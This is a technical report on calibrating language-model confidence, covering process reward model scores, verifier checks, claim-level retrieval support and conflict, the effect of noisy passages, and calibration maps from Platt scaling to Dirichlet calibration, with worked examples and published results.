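A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, often with a number between 0 and 1. To create the training target, a language model writes, say, 16 continuations of a partial solution, and the target is the share that end in the right answer. The score therefore estimates the chance of eventual success. A correct step can get a low score because the rest of the problem is hard, and a step with a slip can get a high one if the language model usually corrects it later.

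Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics, with success rates they measured by sampling continuations. They then retrained the model's final layer to improve its calibration, using 500 questions from the MATH training set. The table gives ECE before and after retraining.

| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–25 |
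|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.476 → 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The original scores were mostly too high, especially on the harder AIME problems. The most impressive improvement was for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, where ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.004. However, the model solves only about 0.4 percent of those problems, so a constant forecast of zero would have a similarly low ECE.

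These errors matter when the score decides how many solutions to sample, but not when scores are only used to choose the best of several solutions, because that choice depends only on their order. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it takes about $\ln(1-C)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts to get at least one success with probability $C$. For $C=0.99$, that is 44 attempts at $p=0.1$ and 2 at $p=0.9$. Using this rule with the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B sampled barely more than one solution per MATH-500 question and got 23 percent right. With the recalibrated scores, it sampled about 41 and got 46 percent right, close to the 48 percent from always sampling 64.

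Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, again found that the scores were too high and corrected them with a more flexible method, which worked well for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. The two papers share an author, their main reward model and both benchmarks, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

Part of the optimism comes from a mismatch between two language models. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score $r$ on a partial solution into two terms:

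$$r-p_{\text{use}}=(r-p_{\text{train}})+(p_{\text{train}}-p_{\text{use}})$$

Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be the chance of success for the model that wrote the training continuations, and $p_{\text{use}}$ the chance for the model now solving the problem. If the reward model gives a score of 0.80 when $p_{\text{train}}$ is 0.75 and $p_{\text{use}}$ is 0.30, the total error is 0.50, of which only 0.05 is the reward model's own. In experiments on visual mathematics problems, errors centred on zero when the problems were familiar and the same model wrote the training and test continuations. Errors shifted upward when a weaker model wrote the test continuations.

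The second term disappears once the solution includes its final answer, because no continuation can change whether that answer is right. Both chances are then 0 or both are 1. The score of the last step is therefore a more natural input for confidence in a finished answer than an average over all steps, although the reward model's error remains.

### Programs that check answers

A unit test or a calculator check gives a pass or fail on one specific property of an answer. Suppose an answer finds the speed of a train that covers 120 km in 1.5 hours by computing 120 × 1.5 = 180. A calculator confirms the multiplication, but the answer is wrong, because the speed is 80 km per hour. How confident to be after a pass depends on how often wrong answers also pass, which can be estimated from the calibration set. UTBoost's extra tests for SWE-bench found many wrong fixes that had passed the original,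 weak tests.

A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, provided the test is valid. So the share of passed tests isn't the probability that a program is correct. A program that passes eight of ten valid tests fails two requirements, so its probability of being fully correct is 0, not 0.8. If the check crashes or times out, the result should have its own value, separate from pass and fail, because a crash or timeout doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

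### Scoring claims against passages

Retrieved documents rarely address a whole answer, so systems usually check its claims one by one. SAFE, which Wang, Khalid and colleagues used for comparison, splits a long answer into self-contained claims and searches for evidence on each. An entailment model then takes one passage and one claim and estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

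Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that passage $j$ entails claim $i$ and $k_{ij}$ the probability that it contradicts it. Three summaries keep most of the useful information:

$$\text{support}_i=\max_j e_{ij},\qquad \text{conflict}_i=\max_j k_{ij},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{support}_i\ge t]$$

Coverage is the share of the $n$ claims whose best support reaches a threshold $t$. For example, an answer might say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes. A search might then find one passage that gives her birthplace and birth year, and another that gives a different birth year.

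| Claim | Passage 1: entails / contradicts | Passage 2: entails / contradicts | Best support | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Born in 1867 | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Won two Nobel Prizes | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, coverage is two thirds. The second claim, about the birth year, has evidence on both sides, and the third, about the prizes, has none. Subtracting conflict from support would hide this difference, because the results, 0.03 and 0.08, are close. All three claims are true, but they call for different next steps. The system should compare the reliability of the two passages about the birth year and search again for evidence about the prizes.

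A support score of 0.96 means that the passage very probably says the same thing as the claim, but the passage may be wrong, so neither support nor conflict is the probability that the claim is true. Taking the maximum score across passages introduces another error, because more passages give more chances for a false match. If each unrelated passage has a 2 percent chance of looking like support, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false match is 33 percent with 20 passages. The map from support to confidence should therefore be applied with the same number of passages as in the calibration set, and preferably with the same retriever.

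Claim-level verdicts also need calibration because the checkers make many mistakes. Wang, Khalid and colleagues found that SAFE with GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.53 on the false claims in SciFact, while their own system reached 0.62. F1 combines the share of "false" verdicts that are right with the share of false claims found, and a perfect score is 1.

### Relevance, missing evidence and contradiction

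A search engine's relevance score is a poor measure of whether a passage supports an answer. BM25, a standard method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while Contriever compares numerical representations of their content. Either can rank a passage highly because it is about the right person, even if it contradicts the answer. In the Curie example, both passages discuss her birth, so they would probably get similar relevance scores.

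A search may find no supporting passage because the claim is false, because the collection doesn't cover the subject, or because the query was poor. The failed search should lower confidence more when a search would be more likely to find support for the claim if it were true. For example, finding no support in a large encyclopedia is stronger evidence against a claim about a famous scientist's date of birth than against a claim about a village shop.

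Evidence may be missing because the system never searched for it. The system by Wang, Khalid and colleagues saves time by skipping retrieval when the model's verdict looks both certain and consistent. In such a system, the evidence field is empty for the claims the model was most confident about. Recording an empty field as zero support would penalise those claims, so "not searched", "nothing found" and "contradiction found" need separate values.

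### How noisy passages affect stated confidence

Retrieval also changes the model's answer and stated confidence, because the model reads the passages before it answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. With ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and retriever.

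They then controlled the evidence by using four types of passage. A gold passage supports the right answer, a counterfactual passage supports a wrong one, a relevant passage is on topic but doesn't contain enough to answer the question, and an irrelevant passage is unrelated to the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all but the gold passages. Two of the models received the gold passage either alone or with two passages of one other type. The table gives ECE averaged over the four question sets, with AUROC in brackets. For three passages, the figures are also averaged over the three positions of the gold passage.

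| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 (0.684) | 0.108 (0.653) |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.492 (0.504) | 0.491 (0.494) |
| Gold and two relevant | 0.142 (0.580) | 0.131 (0.598) |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 (0.549) | 0.121 (0.606) |

Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage. Average confidence stayed about level when Liu and colleagues added these passages, at least on the two question sets for which they plot it. If confidence stays level and exceeds accuracy throughout, a rise of 0.4 in ECE corresponds to a fall in accuracy of about 40 percentage points. The models gave many more wrong answers but stated nearly the same confidence. That confidence also had an AUROC near 0.5, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and recalibrating it without another signal could not have helped much.

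One of their examples shows how a separate conflict score could help. The question asks for the home planet of Maggie's father in an episode of *The Simpsons*. The gold passage names Rigel VII, and two counterfactual passages each name a different planet. Llama-3.1-8B's response mentioned the disagreement, gave one of the wrong planets and stated a confidence of 80 percent. An entailment model that compared each passage with this answer would probably have classified one as supporting it and two as contradicting it.

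Adding relevant or irrelevant passages raised average confidence, even though the passages contained no evidence for the answer. For Llama, ECE rose by 0.05 with relevant passages and 0.07 with irrelevant ones, while for the DeepSeek model it rose by only 0.02 and 0.01. The 95 percent intervals are about ±0.035 for each of three question sets and ±0.08 for the fourth, so the DeepSeek increases could be due to chance.

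Llama also answered without the gold passage. ECE was 0.777 with only counterfactual passages, 0.258 with only relevant ones and 0.273 with only irrelevant ones. With only counterfactual passages, AUROC was 0.416, so the model tended to state more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. With only irrelevant passages, AUROC was 0.738, higher than with the gold passage alone, although calibration was worse. AUROC was probably higher because the model then relies on its own knowledge, which is better for some questions than others, and its confidence partly reflects this.

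Liu and colleagues also retrained the models on about 2,000 examples to assess each passage before stating a confidence. For Llama, average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266 on a mixture of passage types and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.751, but accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points. Before retraining, Llama's self-check, which uses the probability of "True", had an AUROC of only 0.434 on this mixture. A self-check that works without documents therefore needs retesting when the prompt includes them.

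### Helpful and unhelpful passages

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of helpful passages while keeping unhelpful but similar-looking ones in the prompt. They tested LLaMA on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, using models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured calibration with the Brier score rather than ECE, and left out refusals. The table compares agreement among 16 samples with one version of stated confidence.

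| Helpful / unhelpful passages | English: agreement | English: stated | Chinese: agreement | Chinese: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 0 / 10 | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 / 19 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

Adding one helpful passage to nine unhelpful ones greatly improved the Brier score of agreement in both languages. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as extremely well calibrated in this condition, but the Brier score also falls when more answers are right. Qwen answered 86.3 percent of the questions correctly with one helpful passage, so a constant forecast of 0.863 would score 0.118. The model's overall score was 0.079, so its confidence carried some information beyond the higher accuracy.

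Qwen refused 36 percent of the questions when given ten unhelpful passages and no helpful ones, compared with 3 percent when given no passages. Among the questions it should have been able to answer from its own knowledge, refusals rose from 0 to 36 percent. The share of its answers that were right fell from 41 to 17 percent. The Brier scores in the table cover only the questions each model answered, and the passages change which questions those are. This may be why stated confidence in English looks better with ten unhelpful passages than with no passages.

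Another signal is how much the model's uncertainty changes when it is given the passages. Zhou and colleagues used this change, together with the uncertainty without passages, to decide whether the model knew the answer, and allowed a refusal only when it seemed not to. They tested the rule with ten unhelpful passages and compared it with a simple cutoff on uncertainty. For the original model, the share of questions it answered correctly or justifiably refused rose from 44 to 52 percent. Wrongful refusals fell from 77 to 28 percent of the questions it should have answered.

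## Mapping scores to probabilities, from Platt scaling to Dirichlet calibration

Most of the signals described so far are not probabilities of correctness, and those that look like probabilities are usually too high. A calibration map can correct them but can't lower refinement error. The choice between maps therefore depends on how closely each can follow the true relation between score and correctness, and how many labelled answers it needs to avoid fitting noise.

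Several of the maps below work on log-odds. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling multiplies a score $s$ by a slope, adds an intercept and applies σ:

$$g(s)=\sigma(\alpha s+\beta)$$

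To fit it, choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise the log loss on the calibration set:

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln g(s_i)+(1-y_i)\ln(1-g(s_i))\bigr]$$

This is logistic regression with one input. The loss is convex, so standard software can easily find the minimum. There, the mean fitted confidence equals the share of correct answers in the calibration set, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta$ is proportional to the sum of $g(s_i)-y_i$ and is zero at the minimum.

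Platt scaling works with any real-valued score, including the raw output of a reward model. If lower scores mean surer answers, as with semantic entropy, the fitted slope is negative. A score that is already a probability should be converted to log-odds first. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues compared log-odds with raw probabilities as inputs on three groups of two-class problems. Log-odds lowered the Brier score by 0.0030, 0.0025 and 0.034 on average, and raw probabilities lowered it by 0.0016, 0.0005 and 0.011.

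Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature $T$:

$$g(p)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes it away. Berta and colleagues fit $1/T$ instead of $T$, which makes the log loss convex, and find the minimum by repeatedly halving an interval.

Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged and can't move any other confidence across 0.5. This is a serious limit for models that are often wrong. If answers with a confidence of 0.89 are right only 40 percent of the time, temperature scaling can lower that confidence only to just above 0.5. Platt scaling has an intercept, so it can lower it to 0.4.

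### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It finds the non-decreasing function $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl(y_i-m(s_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The standard algorithm sorts the answers by score and starts with each distinct score as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher share of right answers than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and pools their shares, repeating until the share never falls as the score rises. Suppose six answers, in order of rising score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm merges them, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

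The result is a staircase in which each step merges answers with different raw scores, which can raise refinement error. Each step's height depends only on the answers inside it. For a step with 25 answers and a true share of correct answers of 0.8, the standard error of that height is 0.08. The end steps are the most dangerous. In the example, three right answers were enough for a confidence of exactly 1, and log loss is infinite if a later answer with that confidence is wrong.

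CalArena shows this effect in 520 experiments with several classes, where Berta and colleagues applied isotonic regression to one class at a time. The average Brier score improved by 0.0045, but log loss got worse by 0.14. A variant called centred isotonic regression puts each block's share at the block's mean score and draws straight lines between these points, which removes most of the flat steps. It improved the Brier score slightly more, by 0.0051, but log loss still got worse, by 0.10.

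### Beta calibration

Beta calibration comes from an assumption about how confidences are distributed. Suppose the confidences of right answers follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and those of wrong answers follow another. The two densities are proportional to $p^{\alpha_1-1}(1-p)^{\beta_1-1}$ and $p^{\alpha_0-1}(1-p)^{\beta_0-1}$. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of being right as the log of the ratio of these densities plus a constant, so

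$$g(p)=\sigma\bigl(a\ln p-b\ln(1-p)+c\bigr),\qquad a=\alpha_1-\alpha_0,\quad b=\beta_0-\beta_1.$$

We fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ directly by minimising log loss, keeping $a$ and $b$ at or above 0 so that the map never decreases. Setting $a=b$ gives Platt scaling on the log-odds. Setting $c=0$ as well gives temperature scaling, and $a=b=1$ with $c=0$ leaves every confidence unchanged.

The third parameter lets the map treat the two ends of the scale differently. Near 1, $\ln p$ hardly changes, so $b$ controls the curve, while $a$ controls it near 0. For example, $\ln p$ rises by 0.21 between confidences of 0.80 and 0.99, while $-\ln(1-p)$ rises by 3.0. If nearly all of a model's stated confidences lie in that range, the calibration set contains plenty of information about $b$ and little about $a$.

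We can compare the maps on the 100-answer example from the beginning of the report. The best temperature is 2.18. Platt scaling on the log-odds has a slope of 0.51 and an intercept of −0.13, and beta calibration has $a=0.21$, $b=0.58$ and $c=-0.34$.

| Raw confidence | Share right | Temperature | Platt | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
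| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.523 | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

All four bring the Brier score to within 0.0003 of its minimum of 0.202, so they perform almost equally well here. The exact fit of beta calibration is not a reason to prefer it, because three parameters can usually match three groups whatever the labels are. The lowest group has only 20 answers, so its observed share of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.11, far more than the differences between the columns.

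### Choosing a map for one signal

| Map | Parameters | Input | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Probabilities | Probabilities over answer options, very small calibration sets | Can't move a single confidence across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Any real number | Reward scores, log-odds of token probabilities or self-checks | Follows only one S-shaped curve |
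| Beta calibration | 3 | Numbers between 0 and 1 | Confidences that err differently near 0 and near 1 | Needs a rule for exact 0 and 1 |
| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | Anything that can be ordered | Scores with few values, large calibration sets | Flat steps and extreme ends |

Self-consistency with three samples has only three values, so a table of the share of correct answers at each value is enough to calibrate it. Isotonic regression produces that table unless the share correct falls as self-consistency rises. It also did well on coarse scores from an ordinary classifier. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) compared six calibration maps on eleven types of classifier. One type, nearest neighbours, outputs the share of similar training examples with a given label, so its scores come in coarse steps, much like self-consistency. For nearest neighbours,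 isotonic regression had an average rank of 1.6 out of seven on log loss, against 4.8 for beta calibration and 6.5 for temperature scaling.

Scores of exactly zero or one have infinite log-odds, so programs replace them with a nearby number. The choice of that number can matter more than the choice of map. A stated confidence of 100 percent has log-odds of 4.6 if the program caps it at 0.99 and 13.8 if it caps it at 0.999999. If many answers come with "100 percent", the slope of a Platt map will depend heavily on the cap.

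The same problem arises in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which uses Platt scaling to calibrate three signals separately: how confident an answer's wording sounds to language models acting as readers, length-normalised token probability, and agreement among sampled answers. For each signal, the paper describes confidence as a beta distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which measures how closely the readings or samples agree. It applies Platt scaling to the log-odds of the mean and leaves the concentration unchanged because there are no labels for its correct value. For example, a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.2 change a mean of 0.9 to 0.71, while a concentration of 20 stays at 20.

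For agreement, the two beta parameters are the number of samples in the largest group and the number outside it, each set to at least one millionth. The mean has log-odds of 2.2 when nine of ten samples agree and 16.1 when all ten do. A single sample can therefore change the calibration input by about 14, and the size of that change is due only to the chosen minimum. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

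Yeh and colleagues tested five open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, on three question sets. They report that Platt scaling consistently did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which assigns each range of scores its observed share of right answers. The result supports Platt scaling as a default for language models, but it doesn't test combining signals, since each map has a single input. The "retrieval" in the paper's title refers to looking up hedging phrases, such as "probably", whose perceived confidence matches the calibrated one. A language model then uses these phrases to rewrite the answer. The system does not retrieve documents that support or contradict the answer.

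### Deriving Dirichlet calibration

All the maps so far take one number. On a multiple-choice question, the model gives a probability for every option. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, corrects these probabilities together, so the correction to one can depend on the others.

Let $q=(q_1,\dots,q_K)$ be the model's probabilities for $K$ options and $Y$ the right option. The Dirichlet distribution is the extension of the beta distribution to vectors of positive numbers that add up to 1. Assume that among the questions whose right option is $j$, the vectors $q$ follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_{j1},\dots,\alpha_{jK}$. Its density is

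$$f_j(q)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha_j)}\prod_{i=1}^{K}q_i^{\alpha_{ji}-1},$$

where $B(\alpha_j)$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. If $\pi_j$ is the share of questions whose right option is $j$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=j\mid q)=\frac{\pi_j f_j(q)}{\sum_m \pi_m f_m(q)}.$$

Take the logarithm of the numerator:

$$\ln\bigl(\pi_j f_j(q)\bigr)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\underbrace{(\alpha_{ji}-1)}_{w_{ji}}\ln q_i+\underbrace{\ln\pi_j-\ln B(\alpha_j)}_{b_j}.$$

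This is a weighted sum of the $\ln q_i$ plus a constant. Applying softmax to these sums gives back the ratio from Bayes' rule, so the calibrated vector is

$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(W\ln q+b).$$

Kull and colleagues also prove the converse, that every choice of $W$ and $b$ corresponds to some set of Dirichlet distributions. This holds even when $W$ has negative weights, although Dirichlet parameters must be positive. Adding the same number to every entry in a column of $W$ adds the same amount to every option's score, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the columns can always be shifted until all the weights are at least 0.

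The formula is multinomial logistic regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two outcomes, with the log-probabilities as inputs. The map can work even if the vectors don't follow Dirichlet distributions, just as Platt scaling can work on scores that violate the assumptions used to derive it. The test of either formula is how well it fits new answers.

### Special cases and the number of parameters

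Setting $W$ to $1/T$ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, with $b=0$, gives temperature scaling for several options:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_m q_m^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling with $T=2$ takes the square root of each probability and divides by the total. For $q=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, the square roots are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, which add up to 1.600, so the scaled probabilities are about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Applying the same temperature to the top confidence alone, treated as the probability of "right" against "wrong", would give 0.60 instead of 0.52. Scaling the full vector can lower the top probability towards $1/K$ when there are $K$ options, so confidence on a four-option question can get close to 0.25.

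An intercept can change the order of the options, which a temperature cannot. Adding $b=(0,\,0,\,0.5)$ to the example changes the output to 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29, so the third option now ranks above the second. A map with an intercept could correct a preference for certain positions, such as the one that kept Ding's GPT-4.1 models from choosing option D. It can also change which option ranks highest, in which case the system must either change its answer or report a confidence for an option that the map no longer ranks highest.

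With two options, $q=(p,\,1-p)$, and the log-odds of the first option are

$$(w_{11}-w_{21})\ln p+(w_{12}-w_{22})\ln(1-p)+(b_1-b_2).$$

This is the formula of beta calibration, with $a=w_{11}-w_{21}$, $b=w_{22}-w_{12}$ and $c=b_1-b_2$.

The matrix $W$ has $K^2$ entries and $b$ has $K$, so there are $K(K+1)$ parameters. That is 20 for four options, 10,100 for a hundred classes and about a million for a thousand. Adding the same constant to every entry in a column of $W$, or to every entry of $b$, doesn't change the softmax output, so only $K^2-1$ parameters are free. That is 15 for four options and 3 for two.

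A calibration set of a few hundred answers can't determine that many weights reliably, so Kull and colleagues add two penalties to the log loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}w_{ij}^2\;+\;\mu\,\frac1K\sum_j b_j^2$$

The first penalty discourages large off-diagonal weights, which let the probability of one option affect the score of another, and the second discourages large intercepts. The values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ come from cross-validation within the calibration set. The diagonal is not penalized, so as both penalties grow, the map approaches one with a separate temperature for each option. An ordinary penalty on all the weights would shrink the diagonal too, and in the extreme it would give every question the same output. This may be why the version with the ordinary penalty did badly on image sets with 100 classes.

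### What the map can take as input

Dirichlet calibration needs a fixed list of classes that keep their meaning from one question to the next. In image recognition, "cat" is the same class in every picture. In a multiple-choice test, the classes are answer positions, so the calibration map can learn that a model gives too much probability to option A or too little to option D, but nothing about the content of the options.

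If the order of the options is random and the model treats all positions alike, the extra parameters have nothing to learn. By symmetry, the best $W$ then has one value $u$ along the diagonal and another value $v$ everywhere else, and all the intercepts are equal. The score of option $i$ is

$$(u-v)\ln q_i+v\sum_m\ln q_m+\text{constant}.$$

The sum over $m$ is the same for every option, so softmax cancels it, leaving temperature scaling with $T=1/(u-v)$. Dirichlet calibration can therefore beat temperature scaling on shuffled multiple-choice questions only by correcting the model's position bias.

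Open questions have no fixed set of classes. The candidates may be "Paris" and "Lyon" for one question and "1867", "1865" and "1870" for the next, so a weight such as $w_{12}$ has no stable meaning and the size of the matrix changes. Using the model's vocabulary would keep the classes fixed, but with 100,000 tokens the matrix would have about ten billion parameters. In practice, an open answer has to be reduced to "correct" or "incorrect", with one confidence $p$, and Dirichlet calibration then becomes beta calibration.

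The reduction also discards the probabilities of the other options. For example, the option probabilities might be (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) for one question and (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) for another. Beta calibration uses only the 0.50, so it gives both top options the same confidence, while the full map can give them different ones.

Neither version takes outside evidence as input. Suppose two answers have the same $q$, but one fails a unit test and retrieved documents support the other. The map depends only on $q$, so it returns the same confidence for both. Rescaling several signals to add up to 1 and using them as the input vector would also be a mistake. Signals of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 from token probability, a verifier and retrieval support would become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The map would then treat the signals as rival answers, of which exactly one can be right. It would also return the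 same output for original signals of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, although these are much weaker evidence.

A better way is to append the other signals, written as a vector $z$, to the log-probabilities:

$$\hat p=\operatorname{softmax}(W\ln q+Vz+b)$$

This is ordinary multinomial logistic regression, which is a reasonable model, but the Dirichlet derivation no longer justifies it. The Dirichlet distribution describes probabilities that add up to 1 and doesn't specify how a verifier's score is distributed within each class or how it depends on $q$. The formula would follow from Bayes' rule under further assumptions, for example that the signals are independent of $q$ within each class and normally distributed with the same covariances in every class. Without such assumptions, the justification for the formula depends on how well it predicts held-out answers.

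### The original results

The 2019 experiments predate today's language models, and all used ordinary classifiers. Kull and colleagues first tested eleven types of classifier on 21 small datasets, for 231 combinations. They compared six calibration methods and the uncalibrated classifier, and Dirichlet calibration had the best average rank on log loss.

| Method | Average rank on log loss |
|---|---|
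| Dirichlet calibration | 2.25 |
| Beta calibration, one class at a time | 2.92 |
| Binning, equal widths | 3.54 |
| Isotonic regression, one class at a time | 4.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.61 |
| Binning, equal counts | 4.66 |
| No calibration | 5.54 |

The results for neural networks were closer. Kull and colleagues calibrated 14 image classifiers, mostly on 5,000 labelled images each. On log loss, the penalised Dirichlet map had an average rank of 2.93 out of six and temperature scaling 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. Temperature scaling had the lower log loss for five of the six networks with 100 classes. Dirichlet calibration had the lower classwise ECE for five of those six. Classwise ECE averages the calibration error over every class instead of measuring it only for the top one.

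That advantage matters less for language models. Kull and colleagues describe a network whose top confidence was nearly calibrated after temperature scaling, although its probabilities for individual classes were still systematically off. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs the top confidence to be right and may not care about the probabilities of the other options.

They also observed that on many of the networks the fitted Dirichlet map was very close to a temperature.

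### CalArena

CalArena is a much larger test, with nearly 2,000 experiments (the counts for its seven parts add up to 1,791), each pairing one dataset with one trained model. Berta and colleagues collected the models' saved predictions, fitted every map on the validation predictions and scored it on the test predictions. Most experiments use tabular data, with models ranging from logistic regression to recent neural networks. Only 41 use images. For the main ranking, they compute the share of rival methods that each method beats on Brier score improvement in each experiment, then average these win rates across experiments.

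On two-class problems, the top three methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration. Quadratic scaling is Platt scaling with an added term for the squared log-odds. The gains were often small. On the largest set, which had 832 experiments, no method had a win rate much above 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for uncalibrated predictions. The best average improvement in the Brier score on that set was 0.0036, with an interval that included zero. On the 13 image experiments, where the original models were worse calibrated, the best methods improved the score by more than 0.03.

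Binning with equal counts shows why the benchmark does not rank methods by ECE. On those 832 experiments, it reduced ECE by 0.024, more than any other method, but it worsened the Brier score by 0.0044 and came last on that measure.

On problems with more than two classes, the winner was structured matrix scaling. It uses the same formula as Dirichlet calibration, softmax(W ln q + b), and the same $K(K+1)$ parameters. The difference is the penalty. Structured matrix scaling penalises the diagonal, the off-diagonal weights and the intercepts separately, and sets the strength of each penalty from the number of calibration examples and classes. On the 520 table-based experiments the average improvements in the Brier score were as follows, with 95 percent intervals:

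| Method | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.0063 ± 0.0039 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0041 ± 0.0033 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0036 ± 0.0046 |
| Matrix scaling without a penalty | −0.0004 ± 0.0080 |

Berta and colleagues conclude that Dirichlet calibration does not improve substantially on temperature scaling, and by this average it was slightly worse. They attribute this to overfitting. The comparison may slightly understate how well Dirichlet calibration can perform, because CalArena ran every method with fixed settings, while Kull and colleagues tuned the two penalties by cross-validation for each problem. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could help. Still, a method that needs tuning on a small calibration set is at a disadvantage against one that sets its penalties automatically.

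The value of a full matrix also depends on the number of classes. On tabular problems with three classes, structured matrix scaling did worse more often than better compared with smooth curves fitted to one class at a time. It did better more often than worse once the comparison included problems with four to six classes. With 1,000 classes, a full matrix was too slow to fit, and the best method was a weighted average of the original probabilities, their temperature-scaled version and a uniform vector.

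CalArena contains no language models, which Berta and colleagues name as an open area, so its ranking doesn't show which map is best for a language model's answers. On the image models, fitting the maps on log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting them on the networks' raw scores before softmax. That finding probably carries over to language models, so a provider that returns only probabilities is withholding little that these maps could use.

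### Temperature scaling on a language model

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model answered factual questions from five datasets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where many questions require linking several facts. They used a single temperature for all questions, then one that varied with the input. They also tried a self-check and retrained the model with a reward for honest confidence. They measured ECE and counted how many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5.

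| Confidence | Exact matches | ECE | Wrong answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, uncorrected | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Self-check | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| One temperature | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Input-dependent temperature | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Retrained model | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Scaling with a single temperature almost halved ECE, but more than two thirds of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. The self-check barely changed ECE but more than halved the share of overconfident wrong answers.

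Guo and colleagues take the results as evidence that rescaling can't match what retraining achieves. That is fair for temperature scaling, but the figures are weaker evidence about other maps, and the comparison did not include Platt scaling or isotonic regression. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, more than half of the answers above 0.5 are right. Since the model was right on only 24.5 percent of the questions, wrong answers above 0.5 could then make up at most 24.5 percent of all answers, or about 32 percent of the wrong ones. The observed share of wrong answers above 0.5 was 69.4 percent, more than double that limit. The temperature-scaled confidence was therefore still badly calibrated (assuming an exact match is the label), and a map with an intercept could have lowered the share further. Even a constant confidence of 0.245 would have brought both ECE and that share to zero.

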